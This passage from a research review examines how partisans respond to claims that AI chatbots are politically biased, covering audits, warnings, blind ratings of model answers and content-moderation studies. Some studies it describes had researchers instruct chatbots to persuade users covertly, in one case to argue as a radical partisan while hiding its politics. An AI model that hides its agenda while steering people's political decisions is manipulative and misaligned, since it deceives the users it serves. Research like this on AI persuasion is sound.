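*Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* (Hemesath and Tepe, 2025) is the closest match to an AI audit and used the same kind of table. Its two online experiments showed German adults, recruited with quotas for age, gender, education and region, what looked like scientific evaluations of an AI system. The 1,692 participants in the first experiment read about AI that handles applications for parking permits. The 2,464 in the second read about self-driving cars and about software that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend.

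In one version of the parking table, 348 applicants were satisfied with human clerks and 98 were dissatisfied, while 202 were satisfied with the AI system and 41 were dissatisfied. The AI did better, satisfying 83% of its applicants compared with 78% for the clerks, but a reader who compared only the numbers of satisfied applicants would pick the clerks. Other participants saw the same table with the labels swapped, which made the clerks the correct answer. For a control group, the labels were "Municipality A" and "Municipality B".

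Before showing the tables, Hemesath and Tepe measured participants' feelings about AI with a standard questionnaire. These feelings made no difference to how well the control group read the parking table. When the labels mentioned AI, people whose feelings strongly favoured the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely than the control group to find it, and people whose feelings strongly opposed it were more than 20 points less likely. The effect was similar for self-driving cars. For the prison software, unwelcome results lowered accuracy, but welcome ones did not significantly raise it.

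These effects are large, and the control group shows that they did not come from differences in arithmetic, but they may not come from what participants wanted to be true either. Only 52% of answers about the parking permits were correct, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A participant who can't work out the table has to guess, and one who believes that AI is unreliable might reasonably guess that the clerks did better. Even a participant who can do the sum may check it only when their first impression looks wrong. Both behaviours require a prior belief, but no desire for it to be true. The same objection applies to Kahan's gun table.

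The study also provides little evidence about the effect of party. Participants' views on whether the government should regulate AI more strictly had a clear effect only in the prison example, where they reduced accuracy by up to 15 points. Political ideology did not substantially affect the results. Hemesath and Tepe found that people who like or dislike AI misread evaluations of it. A reader of a bias audit may also like or dislike AI, but that attitude could conflict with their partisanship. For example, a Republican who is enthusiastic about AI may still want to hear that ChatGPT leans left.

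### Experiments that try to isolate the motive

Kim, in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, tried to vary the motive itself. The experiments concerned whether the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health care law, had raised or lowered health costs, a question that both parties considered important. In the first experiment, 1,514 people read either an unrelated text or an article for or against the law, with strong or weak evidence. Democrats and Republicans changed their views in the same direction, whichever side the article took. Strong evidence changed their views more than weak evidence did, but weak evidence did not produce more partisan bias, which fits poorly with the theory that people reject whatever they can find a way to refute.

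In the second experiment, Kim had 4,506 people do a short writing task first. Some wrote about what dissatisfied them in their own party, and others wrote about why they preferred it and disliked the other party. They then read an article about the law or an unrelated one about Greek debt. Half of the articles about the law were polite, and the other half added insults to the same facts, such as calling Republicans in Washington "idiotic".

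When people had criticised their own party and read a polite article, welcome information moved their attitudes by 4 percentage points and unwelcome information by 6. When the writing task, the article or both were hostile, welcome information moved their attitudes by 7 points and unwelcome information by 3. In these hostile settings, Democrats and Republicans who read about the law ended up, on average, 5 points further apart than those who read about Greece.

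Readers may reasonably discount an insulting article because it seems less reliable. But the writing task also made a difference when the article was polite. The same polite article in favour of the law raised support by 6 points among Republicans who had criticised their own party, and had no effect on those who had just written about disliking Democrats. This is strong evidence for motivated reasoning, although writing about the other party's faults might also remind people of honest reasons to distrust claims that help it. The participants were online volunteers and the study covered a single law, so the size of the effect may not generalise.

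In *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, Lilley and Wheaton (2024) instead compared how people respond to a statistic with how they say they would respond. They questioned 2,000 Americans about subjects such as climate change, policing and taxes on the top 1%. Participants first guessed a statistic, such as what percentage of people shot and killed by police were black, according to The Washington Post's database. The answer was 26.4%, lower than most people guessed and much lower than most Democrats guessed. Some participants learned the figure and then said whether they thought the police were systemically racist. Others said what they would think *if* the figure were 26.4%, without being told that it was. A control group simply gave an opinion.

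People who considered the figure as a hypothetical predicted that their opinions would differ clearly from the control group's, but the opinions of people who learned it as a fact were statistically indistinguishable from the control group's. The gap was larger for facts that went against a participant's politics. Lilley and Wheaton also told the hypothetical group the truth at the end of the survey. Most of the gap then disappeared on the question this group had already answered, as if they felt bound by their prediction, but on a closely related question it was almost as large as before.

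The design depends on people's predictions being a fair standard, which is doubtful. Participants in the hypothetical group considered three different figures in turn, which tends to invite three different answers, and it is easy to claim an open mind. The larger gap for unwelcome facts is better evidence, but Lilley and Wheaton counted a fact as unwelcome to one party if it was closer to the other party's typical guess, so unwelcome facts were also more surprising. People can doubt a surprising figure when a survey presents it as true, but in a hypothetical question they are meant to take it for granted.

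Thaler's experiment on trust in news avoids this problem, because its messages were equally surprising in either direction. Lilley and Wheaton note that its participants were more likely to call a message true if it favoured their party, but no more likely to do so if it was actually true.

Zhang and Rand asked 3,206 partisans to rate the accuracy of ten nonpolitical headlines, such as a cardiologist's warning about the keto diet, and then showed them another participant's rating. They told some people it came from a Trump voter and others that it came from a Biden voter, but the rating always matched the average of three professional fact-checkers. With one cent at stake, Democrats moved their ratings 69% less towards advice from a Republican than towards the same advice from a Democrat. Republicans gave advice from either party about equal weight.

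The Democrats seem to have sincerely believed that Republicans were worse at the task, although the two parties did almost equally well. When Zhang and Rand told participants that the other party's member had done better in 17 of 20 pairs, participants raised their estimate of the chance that the other party was better by about 19 percentage points. This suggests that the distrust came more from a mistaken belief than from wishful thinking. The task was nonpolitical, however, and people may care much less about who is right about diets than about whether a chatbot favours their opponents.

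### Why people move towards evidence they mark down

The 2014 repetition of the death-penalty experiment was one of three experiments that Guess and Coppock reported in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018). In each, they randomly assigned which evidence people saw. A nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans saw graphs on gun control soon after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. In the other two experiments, 1,169 people watched videos about the minimum wage and 686 read various combinations of studies on the death penalty, according to the corrected counts in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*.

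Guess and Coppock made 24 estimates of how the evidence affected supporters and opponents. In 23 of them, people's views moved in the direction of the evidence, though only 11 were statistically significant and the gun-control graphs hardly changed anyone's views. The pattern is clearest in the death-penalty results. On a seven-point scale, belief in deterrence was about one point higher among people who read two studies that found deterrence than among people who read two that found the opposite. This difference was nearly the same for supporters and opponents. The effect on attitudes to the death penalty itself was smaller, about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents.

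Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues that new information normally moves different groups in the same direction and by about the same small amount, even when they start far apart. Coppock concludes that the belief in backlash, the idea that people react against unwelcome evidence, came from weak experiments. The claim is about averages, and Guess and Coppock concede that these could hide some individuals who do react against the evidence.

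In the death-penalty experiment, people who rated the unwelcome study lower belonged to a group whose views shifted in response to such studies. These results are compatible because a reader can think a study is poor and still treat it as slightly better than no evidence. The wary reader in the earlier example did this when an untrusted audit raised their belief from 50% to 57%.

Parallel movement can even hide a large difference in how people weigh the evidence. Suppose a Republican is 90% sure that a chatbot leans left, a Democrat is 50% sure, and both read an audit that reports a left lean. The Republican admires the audit and gives it a likelihood ratio of 3, while the Democrat thinks little of it and gives it a ratio of 1.3. By Bayes' rule, the Republican's confidence rises from 90% to 96.4% (odds of 9:1 to 27:1), and the Democrat's rises from 50% to 56.5% (odds of 1:1 to 1.3:1). Each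 has moved by about six and a half points, so their lines on the graph would look parallel.

The experiments on parallel movement are strong evidence against the idea that unwelcome findings usually backfire, but much weaker evidence that the two parties treat such findings fairly. Kim's results suggest that the setting also matters, since the two parties moved together in a calm setting and apart in a hostile one. Lilley and Wheaton's participants barely moved, perhaps because the questions asked for opinions only indirectly related to the fact, and a person can accept a statistic about police shootings without changing their mind about police budgets.

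### Whether one party is more biased

*At least bias is bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2019) pooled 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. Most of the experiments compared how people judged the same kind of information when it suited their politics and when it didn't. Liberals and conservatives were almost equally biased towards information that suited their politics.

Baron and Jost (2019) replied that this was a false equivalence. They argued that many of the pooled experiments didn't measure bias, since prior beliefs could explain the results. If one side's beliefs are better founded, it is entitled to be more sceptical of information that contradicts them, so equal scores would hide a difference in bias. Baron and Jost also cited other research in which conservatives were on average more dogmatic and did worse on tests of reflective thinking.

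The first objection is a good one, but if these experiments can't measure bias, they can't show either that the two sides are equally biased or that conservatives are more biased. The evidence on thinking styles is less relevant because it doesn't show how either side treats an unwelcome finding.

The newer experiments don't settle whether one party is more biased than the other. Kim found that hostility made both parties more resistant. Zhang and Rand found bias only among Democrats, but they collected their data between 12 January and 9 February 2021, just after Trump supporters had attacked the Capitol. They also described the Republican advisers as Trump voters, and they had trouble recruiting Republicans online, so those who took part may have been unusual. It seems reasonable to start by assuming, without much confidence, that the parties are about equally biased.

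Most auditors have found that AI models lean left, so Democrats have faced more unwelcome results than Republicans. The two parties would therefore react differently to published audits even if they were equally biased. If Democrats criticise audits more often than Republicans do, that alone does not show that they reason worse.

### From these experiments to audits

Participants in the German study could work out the right answer from the four numbers they were given, but readers of an audit can't check its result this way. Rozado's ranking, for example, is based on thousands of pieces of generated text, and hardly any reader will recount the phrases, repeat the prompts or check an AI judge's scores. Readers therefore have to decide whether to trust the auditor, and reasonable distrust can play a much larger part than it did in the experiments with tables. So the size of the effect in the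 German study is a poor guide to how much motivated reasoning to expect with audits.

Guess and Coppock's participants are a better comparison because, like audit readers, they couldn't check the data behind the graphs, and they still changed their views a little. But the graphs on gun control came from a fictitious academic article with no known political leaning, while real audits come from organisations such as the Manhattan Institute or The Washington Post. Coppock does not count signals about which group supports a position as persuasive information, and suspects that they are one of the main reasons groups disagree. An audit from a partisan source gives readers both evidence and a group signal, so it is less certain that opposing partisans would change their views in parallel.

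People also seldom read about an audit in a calm setting. A news story about one may quote Trump on "woke Marxist lunacy" or appear in a feed full of insults. Such settings are closer to Kim's hostile conditions than to the polite ones. Any effect of a single audit may also be short-lived. In Kim's first experiment, most of the effects had faded by the follow-up 80 days later, and people forgot welcome facts as easily as unwelcome ones.

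Hemesath and Tepe suggest, but did not run, an experiment that would come closer to an audit. Researchers would show everyone the same table, but tell some people that it comes from an independent scientific body and others that it comes from a partisan think tank. This would show how much the source matters when readers could in principle check the numbers themselves. But by Tappin and colleagues' objection to party cues, it would still not separate distrust of the think tank from a wish to reject its findings.

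## Experiments that tell people a system is biased

Someone who reads a bias audit learns that a system may favour one side. Some experimenters have put people in nearly that position by telling them about a charge of bias, showing them slanted material or warning them about a chatbot. These experiments are more relevant to how partisans interpret audits than those on the death penalty or gun control, because the unwelcome claim is about bias.

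People who are told that a system is biased can differ in whether they believe the charge, how serious they consider it, and whether they want the bias corrected. Reasonable distrust of the accuser mostly affects whether they believe it. If a researcher asks them to assume the charge is true, the accuser's honesty no longer matters. If partisans still disagree about how serious the bias is, the disagreement must come from something else, such as their values or a wish to keep an advantage.

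Most people say they oppose bias even when it would help them. *When do we care about political neutrality?* (Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2018) cites an American poll in which clear majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents wanted congressional districts drawn without partisan bias, even if bias would win their own party more seats. The paper reports three studies, with 886 participants in all, that tested whether people keep to this principle when they face a particular case.

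### The charge against Facebook

On 9 May 2016, the technology website Gizmodo published a claim by a former Facebook worker that staff routinely kept news of interest to conservatives out of the site's "trending" section. Facebook denied it. Within two weeks, the company said its internal investigation had found no evidence of bias, but that it would reduce the role of human judgement in the section.

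Between 23 and 29 May, Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan gave 196 Americans a 200-word summary of the charge and Facebook's response, then asked how far they believed the charge, from 1 ("To no degree") to 5 ("To a very large degree"). Conservatives averaged 3.61 and liberals 2.58. Motivated reasoning could explain this gap, but so could different prior beliefs about Facebook or different views on whether a company can be trusted to investigate itself.

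When the researchers then asked everyone to suppose that the charge was true, 92.2% of conservatives and 65.4% of liberals said the workers' actions would be political bias against conservatives. The table shows how they answered two further questions under the same assumption.

| | Conservatives who called it bias | Liberals who called it bias | Liberals and conservatives who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
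| Facebook should change how it selects news | 91.5% | 75.7% | 22.0% |
| Average seriousness (1 = not at all, 7 = very) | 5.17 | 3.80 | 2.61 |

Three-quarters of the liberals who saw a bias in their own favour still wanted Facebook to fix it, so neutrality clearly mattered to some of them. They differed from conservatives more on how serious the bias was than on whether they wanted a change. The gap in seriousness ratings, about 1.4 points, is nearly as large as the typical spread of answers within each group. The gap in wanting a change is less certain, because the percentages imply that the two groups included only about 47 conservatives and 70 liberals.

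These comparisons also leave out the third of liberals who did not call the actions bias. If they are included, the published figures imply that at least 84% of conservatives wanted a change, compared with at most 58% of liberals. A political dispute about an audit would probably look more like this comparison, because small disagreements about whether something is bias and whether it needs fixing add up.

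The Facebook study can't show that people judge bias more harshly *because* it hurts their side. Facebook was accused only of bias against conservatives, so every conservative in the sample was on the harmed side and every liberal on the side that benefited. Conservatives may be stricter about slanted news, whichever party it favours. Ruling this out would have required some participants to read that Facebook had suppressed liberal news. Comparisons of how Democrats and Republicans react to real AI audits have the same problem, since nearly all the prominent audits report a left lean.

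### Varying the direction of the slant

Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan dealt with this problem in Israel, where they could use articles for and against the right-wing prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In a preliminary study, 346 Israelis read a news article about Netanyahu and rated its slant. They then said whether, as editor, they would approve it or demand a correction. Among people who had voted for left-wing or right-wing parties, 49% of those who thought the article was slanted against their side demanded a correction, compared with 21% of those who thought it favoured their side and 6% of those who thought it neutral.

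Everyone in that study read the same article, so participants' own judgments of it determined which group they were in. A critical mood might lead someone both to see the article as hostile and to demand a correction. In the main experiment, the researchers therefore randomly gave 344 other Israelis one of two articles about a speech by Netanyahu at the United Nations, one favourable to him and the other hostile. These are the percentages who demanded a correction.

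| | Favourable to Netanyahu | Hostile to Netanyahu |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing voters | 30.6% | 25.0% |
| Right-wing voters | 13.2% | 54.6% |

Each side demanded more corrections than the other when the article went against it. If right-wing voters were simply stricter, they would have demanded more corrections to both articles. This comparison, which the Facebook study lacked, is good evidence that reactions to slant depend on whom the slant hurts.

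In the table, right-wing voters were 41 percentage points more likely to demand a correction when the article was hostile to their side, while for left-wing voters the difference was only about 6 points. This does not show that the right was more partisan, because the two articles were not equally slanted. On the seven-point scale, participants placed the article hostile to the right 1.3 points from neutral and the one favourable to the right only 0.6 points. The more slanted article probably gave everyone more to correct, which would exaggerate the right's apparent partisanship and hide some of the left's. If both sides are equally partisan, averaging the two differences cancels out the inequality between the articles and gives an effect of about 24 points.

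Among partisans who saw a slant against their side, 50.5% demanded a correction. Those who saw a slant in their favour did so about as often (15.8%) as those who saw no slant (12.5%). Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan concluded that, in some cases, partisans do not care much about bias as such. Using the random assignment, they estimated that seeing a slant against one's side, rather than a favourable slant or none, raises the chance of demanding a correction by about 48 percentage points. The estimate assumes that the article affected people's demands only through the slant they saw in it.

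That assumption is open to doubt, and so is the researchers' view that motivated reasoning explains the result. A right-wing voter who sincerely thinks Netanyahu's policies are sound will probably think that a hostile article contains mistakes, and editors are supposed to correct mistakes. Random assignment ensures that an article's slant is unrelated to the reader's party, but it cannot separate the effect of disliking an article from the effect of thinking it is wrong. The researchers had no objective measure of how much correction either article needed, and they did not claim to know which side had reacted correctly.

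The researchers checked whether people were just saying whatever would help their side. If so, a hostile article should lead directly to demands for correction, whatever slant the person reported. In their analysis, a hostile article raised demands by about 17 points, and about 11 of these came through perceived slant. The remaining 6 points, the direct effect, were statistically indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that most participants meant what they said, but the margin of error is wide enough that the direct effect could have been as large as 20 points.

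### Disagreement that survives agreement on the facts

Two people can accept an audit's finding and still disagree about what to do, for reasons unrelated to which side benefits. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) studied this kind of disagreement over false posts on social media in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*. They call it a "preference gap", where one party favours removing false content more than the other does, whoever benefits from it. They distinguish it from a "fact gap", where the parties disagree about what is false, and from "party promotion", where people want to keep falsehoods that help their side.

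In the summer of 2021, researchers showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans two false headlines each, one that suited the participant's party and one that suited the other. In one headline that suited Republicans, Joe Biden had broken his own mask mandate hours after signing it. They told participants that fact-checkers had established that each headline was false, and then asked whether a social media company should remove it.

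Democrats wanted to remove 69% of the headlines and Republicans 34%. Republicans wanted to remove the same share whichever party a headline helped. Democrats wanted to remove 75% of the headlines that helped Republicans and 64% of those that helped their own party. They favored their own party somewhat, but this 11-point difference was much smaller than the 35-point gap between the parties. Republicans said removing a headline would be censorship 65% of the time, and Democrats 29%.

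Some participants did not accept the fact-checkers' verdict. They rated about 20% of the headlines as accurate, and both parties did so more often for headlines that suited them. Appel and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the answers of people who agreed that the headline was false. The gap between the parties stayed about the same, and the favouritism among Democrats shrank slightly. People who accept that a headline is false might differ from other members of their party in ways the researchers did not measure, although the study's supplement shows that they were similar in age, gender, income and education.

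Other researchers have also found that the side a post comes from matters less than expected. Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, asked 2,564 people whether they would remove posts such as denials of the Holocaust or of an election result. The poster's political party had little or no effect on participants' decisions, but Republican and Democratic participants differed overall in what they decided.

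The Facebook result could also reflect a preference gap. Facebook was accused of *suppressing* news, and someone who objects to platforms suppressing anything would want this stopped even if their own side benefited. In 2021, more Republicans than Democrats held views of that kind. If the same was true in 2016, conservatives could have judged Facebook more harshly without applying a double standard.

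Likewise, a Republican and a Democrat could agree on how far left ChatGPT leans but disagree about whether the government should make its developer change it, because they differ on regulating companies or on free speech. Those views may also change. Appel and colleagues note that, in a study published about 15 years earlier, Democrats were more protective of free speech than Republicans, so people may be following the current positions of their party's leaders.

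### Warning people that ChatGPT opposes their party

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) ran the experiment closest to an AI audit, reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They told Americans that ChatGPT was slanted against their party and then measured how much ChatGPT could change their minds.

The researchers recruited 2,144 participants online in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant agreed with at least one of six popular claims that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, or that every immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for a citizen. Each then discussed one such claim with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence.

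Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups.

- The control group saw only a waiting screen.
- The second group read a general notice that AI systems aim for balance but are not perfectly neutral. It advised treating their answers as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth".
- The third group read a light partisan warning. Republicans learned that ChatGPT's training data included a lot of "left-leaning material from mainstream media, academic sources, and progressive websites", which might bias it against conservative positions. Democrats read a matching text about cable news, X and conservative websites.
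- The fourth group read a strong partisan warning, which added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Biden, and they saw a photograph of Altman with the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read about Altman's $1 million gift to Trump's inaugural fund and saw Altman with Trump.

Afterwards, participants again rated their agreement with the claim on a scale from 0 to 4. Agreement fell by an average of 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 after the light warning and 0.86 after the strong one. The warnings therefore reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by about 23% and 28%, respectively. The margins of error are fairly wide (16% to 40% for the strong warning), and the two warnings may have been equally effective. In the control group, 34.4% of participants abandoned the claim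 altogether, compared with 22.1% after the strong warning. The general notice made no detectable difference.

Believing that ChatGPT was hostile therefore reduced its influence but left most of it intact. The effect was somewhat larger among Democrats than Republicans, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The strong warning also made people rate ChatGPT as less persuasive, made them less willing to let it challenge their opinions again, and slightly lowered their trust in AI chatbots generally.

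After the conversation, participants also said which way they thought ChatGPT leaned. Among those who had read no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against their party. Both partisan warnings made that belief more common in both parties, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. So a paragraph of text that wasn't based on an audit persuaded some Democrats that ChatGPT leans right, the opposite of what most auditors have found. This fits hostile media perception, since people seem quite ready to believe that a source is against them. But DiGiuseppe and Robison told nobody that ChatGPT favoured their own party, so their experiment doesn't show whether people would accept that claim as easily.

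### Whether the warnings caused motivated reasoning

DiGiuseppe and Robison examined the conversations to learn why the warnings worked. If participants were using the warning as a shortcut to ignore ChatGPT, they should have written less. If the warning had made them defensive, they should have dismissed ChatGPT's evidence or argued back. The researchers had an AI judge compare pairs of conversations and decide which participant was more argumentative and, in a separate run, which was more dismissive. They combined the comparisons into a score for each participant, similar to a chess rating.

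People who had read the strong warning wrote and argued more, but showed little sign of being more dismissive. The researchers concluded that this pattern best fits directional motivated reasoning.

The extra arguing fits an accuracy goal about equally well. Someone who wants the truth and hears that an adviser is slanted should question the adviser harder. The AI judge was told to count participants as argumentative if they challenged the assistant or demanded justification, among other things, and a careful reader would do both. Participants may also have argued more because they were less persuaded, rather than the other way around. Ignoring or dismissing ChatGPT would have been better evidence of a closed mind, and the researchers found little of either.

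Nobody read a warning of bias *towards* their own party, which is the most important gap in the design. If such a warning also reduced persuasion by 28%, people would be discounting any source they believed to be slanted, which is reasonable distrust. If it had no effect, or made ChatGPT more persuasive, the reaction would clearly depend on party. That result would rule out general distrust of slanted sources, the simplest alternative to motivated reasoning. It would not prove motivated reasoning, though, because many partisans sincerely think the other side's sources are less accurate, as the Democrats in Zhang and Rand's experiment did.

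Motivated reasoning should also be stronger in people who care more about their party. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference between strong and weak partisans, or between people who strongly disliked the other party and people who did not. This is weak evidence against their explanation, because they chose the sample size to detect the main effect, and comparing subgroups takes many more people.

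In another of their checks, the warnings' effect persisted whether or not a participant's mistaken belief fitted their party, which is hard to explain on either account. For example, some Republicans supported rent control, and ChatGPT argued against it, as most conservatives do. A Republican who believes that ChatGPT leans left should find this argument *more* convincing than usual, because it goes against the model's supposed bias. A Republican who wants to defend the party's positions should also welcome it.

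Perhaps participants did not think about which side each argument helped and instead followed a simpler rule, such as not trusting a program they had just heard was biased, or not giving in to an opponent. The first rule requires no political motive, although the second might.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's best evidence that party matters is that the partisan warnings reduced persuasion and the general notice did not. But the general notice was also much milder. It told people that the training data were diverse, that the systems were designed to give balanced answers and that companies were working to reduce bias. Some participants may have found it reassuring.

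In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that a stronger general warning did reduce a chatbot's effect on people's political views, by about 46%. They ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total, who talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their views. Some first read that language models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning did not mention any party.

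In the second experiment, Orchinik and Rand also told some people which way the chatbot would argue, for example that it would try to make them agree that the country needed more emphasis on traditional family ties. Adding the direction made no significant difference. The general warning reduced the change in people's views by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the warning with the direction reduced it by 3.5. Both estimates are imprecise, so the direction could still matter somewhat. The more specific warning also covered only a single issue and did not say that the chatbot supported a party.

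The two teams used different topics and measured views on different scales, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Still, Orchinik and Rand's result makes it likely that much of what DiGiuseppe and Robison found was an ordinary reaction to hearing that a source has an agenda. That reaction was reasonable in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, where the researchers really had told the chatbot to persuade people. Motivated reasoning may also have contributed in the partisan experiment, but we can't tell from the design whether it did, or how much.

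### People who notice a slant for themselves

An audit helps chatbot users only if knowing about a slant changes how they respond to it. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that people who noticed a slant unaided were influenced as much as people who did not.

The 299 participants, half Democrats and half Republicans, talked to a version of GPT-3.5, which is now long outdated. Without telling participants, the researchers had instructed the model to answer as a "radical left US Democrat", a "radical right US Republican" or a neutral citizen, and to hide its politics. In one task, participants learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end in divorce. In another, they played a mayor dividing spare money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans.

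Participants generally moved towards the model's position, even when it opposed their party's. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats cut education's share of the money by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

At the end, Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether the model had been biased. In the slanted groups, 54% said it probably or definitely had been. These participants and the others did not differ significantly in how far they had moved.

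This seems to contradict the experiments with warnings, but it is weaker evidence. Nobody assigned people to notice the slant, and the question came after the conversation, when the model had already influenced them. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that their sample may have been too small to detect an effect. The 54% figure may also overstate how many people noticed the slant, because some people would call any chatbot biased and the analysis did not account for how often users of the neutral model did so.

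The timing of a warning may matter too. People warned before a conversation can question each argument as they read it, whereas someone who realises halfway through that a chatbot is slanted may already have accepted some of its points. If so, an audit would help people more if they read it before using a chatbot than afterwards, but no one seems to have tested this.

People may also accept particular facts from a source they know is on the other side. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent...*, had 705 Americans check political headlines with chatbots that leaned left or right. The researchers made each chatbot's slant easy to guess without stating it outright. They listed outlets each chatbot would use, such as MSNBC and Mother Jones for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, and marked left-leaning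 sources in blue and right-leaning ones in red.

Participants came to trust true headlines more and false ones less, even when the chatbot was from the other political side. The chatbot's politics mattered only for true headlines that were politically distant from the participant. For those, a politically distant chatbot raised trust less than usual. For false headlines, He and colleagues found no such difference. Participants also tended to follow the chatbots when the chatbots were wrong, so being open to the other side's chatbot was not always good.

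All this makes it unlikely that partisans automatically reject whatever comes from a system they associate with their opponents. But a chatbot checking a news headline can point to sources that settle whether the headline is true, whereas an audit is about whether the chatbot itself is fair, and readers may disagree about what fairness would be.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to randomly vary the direction of an AI audit's result and measure who believes it. Each of the studies above lacks part of this design. Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan varied the direction of a slant, but in news articles that participants judged for themselves. Their Facebook study told participants about an accusation of bias, but only in one direction. DiGiuseppe and Robison told participants that an AI model was slanted, but always against the participant's party, and they mainly wanted to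 know whether the model could still persuade people.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) randomly assigned Democrats and Republicans to a chatbot that took the side of their own party or the other party, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. This design includes the in-party condition missing from DiGiuseppe and Robison's, but the chatbot's party was a role it played rather than an auditor's finding. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) compares reactions to algorithms that treat racial groups equally, that discriminate, or that are meant to make up for past discrimination. The more liberal participants were, the more they trusted and supported algorithms meant to make up for past discrimination. People's politics evidently affect which biases they accept in an algorithm, but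 a racial preference is not a party slant, and many people have principled reasons to support or oppose such a preference.

The basic version of the missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could randomly vary whether an audit reports a left lean, a right lean or none, and ask participants separately whether they believe the result, how serious it would be if true, and whether the company should change the model.

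Tappin and colleagues' objection to outcome switching would apply to the answers about belief, since changing the result also changes how plausible it seems. Questions that assume the result is true would avoid this problem, because participants wouldn't have to decide whether to believe it. But Lilley and Wheaton's experiment showed that people's answers about a hypothetical fact can differ from how they respond when they actually learn it. Partisans may also have sincere reasons to think a lean in one direction does more harm.

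A researcher could examine people's motives more directly by asking them how large a lean a company should have to correct. Participants would be randomly assigned to answer either before or after learning which way the model leaned. If they care only about neutrality, both groups should on average choose the same standard. If people who know that the lean favours their side choose a more lenient standard, and people who know that it hurts their side choose a stricter one, doubts about the auditor could not easily explain the difference.

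## Studies in which both parties rate AI answers

A reader who rejects an audit may distrust the auditor, the company that made the model, or the test. Some researchers have removed most of these reasons by showing people AI answers without naming the model, so the raters can't be reacting to Elon Musk or Sam Altman. If the raters still disagree along political lines, they must read the text differently, use different standards of fairness, or feel differently about AI in general.

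### Blind comparisons of 24 models

The Dartmouth and Stanford study is the largest of this kind. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They showed the anonymised answers in pairs to 10,007 Americans and collected 180,126 judgements, about 18 per person, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). The Washington Post later reused the study's questions.

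Grimmer described the procedure in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. Respondents said which of two answers was more biased, or that both or neither were. They then said which way the bias went. Pairs are useful because judging which of two answers leans further is easier than judging how far a single answer is from neutral.

One question was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered yes, because abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The answer did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and raters saw it as left-leaning. They rated an answer from Google's Gemini as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning.

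Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Democrats saw a left lean in the models of seven of the eight companies. Republicans saw one in all eight and thought it was larger. Raters saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's, and the second most in those of Musk's company xAI. The averages for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral, so some of the leans counted above must have been very small.

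The scores also vary a lot between models. OpenAI's o3 averaged −0.17, where negative scores favour Democrats, and raters saw a left lean on 27 topics and no lean on the other three. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, with a left lean on six topics, a right lean on three and none on 21. If each judgement counts as −1, 0 or +1, a score of −0.17 means that "left" judgements outnumbered "right" ones by 17 percentage points. Many individual judgements of o3 must therefore have been "neutral" or "right", so agreement between the parties' averages does not mean that nearly everyone saw a slant.

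The three researchers repeated the exercise with the main models available in late summer 2025. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports that raters placed Grok furthest left and saw all five models except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning. Republicans again saw more left slant than Democrats or independents did, but Democrats also saw it in three of the five models.

Grok's result is good evidence that the blinding worked, because raters who knew the model's name would probably have expected it to lean right, given how Musk promotes it. The result is a poor guide to Grok today because xAI has changed the model several times since.

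### The shared lean and the party gap

The ratings contain both an agreement and a disagreement, and some simple arithmetic separates them. Treat the average of the two parties' ratings as the shared lean, and the difference between them as the party gap. Then:

Republicans' rating = shared lean + half the gap

Democrats' rating = shared lean − half the gap

A positive rating means that people see a left lean. Democrats see one only if the shared lean is bigger than half the gap between the parties' ratings. This was true of seven companies' models in the original study and three models in the repeat, so the parties agreed more than they disagreed about most models.

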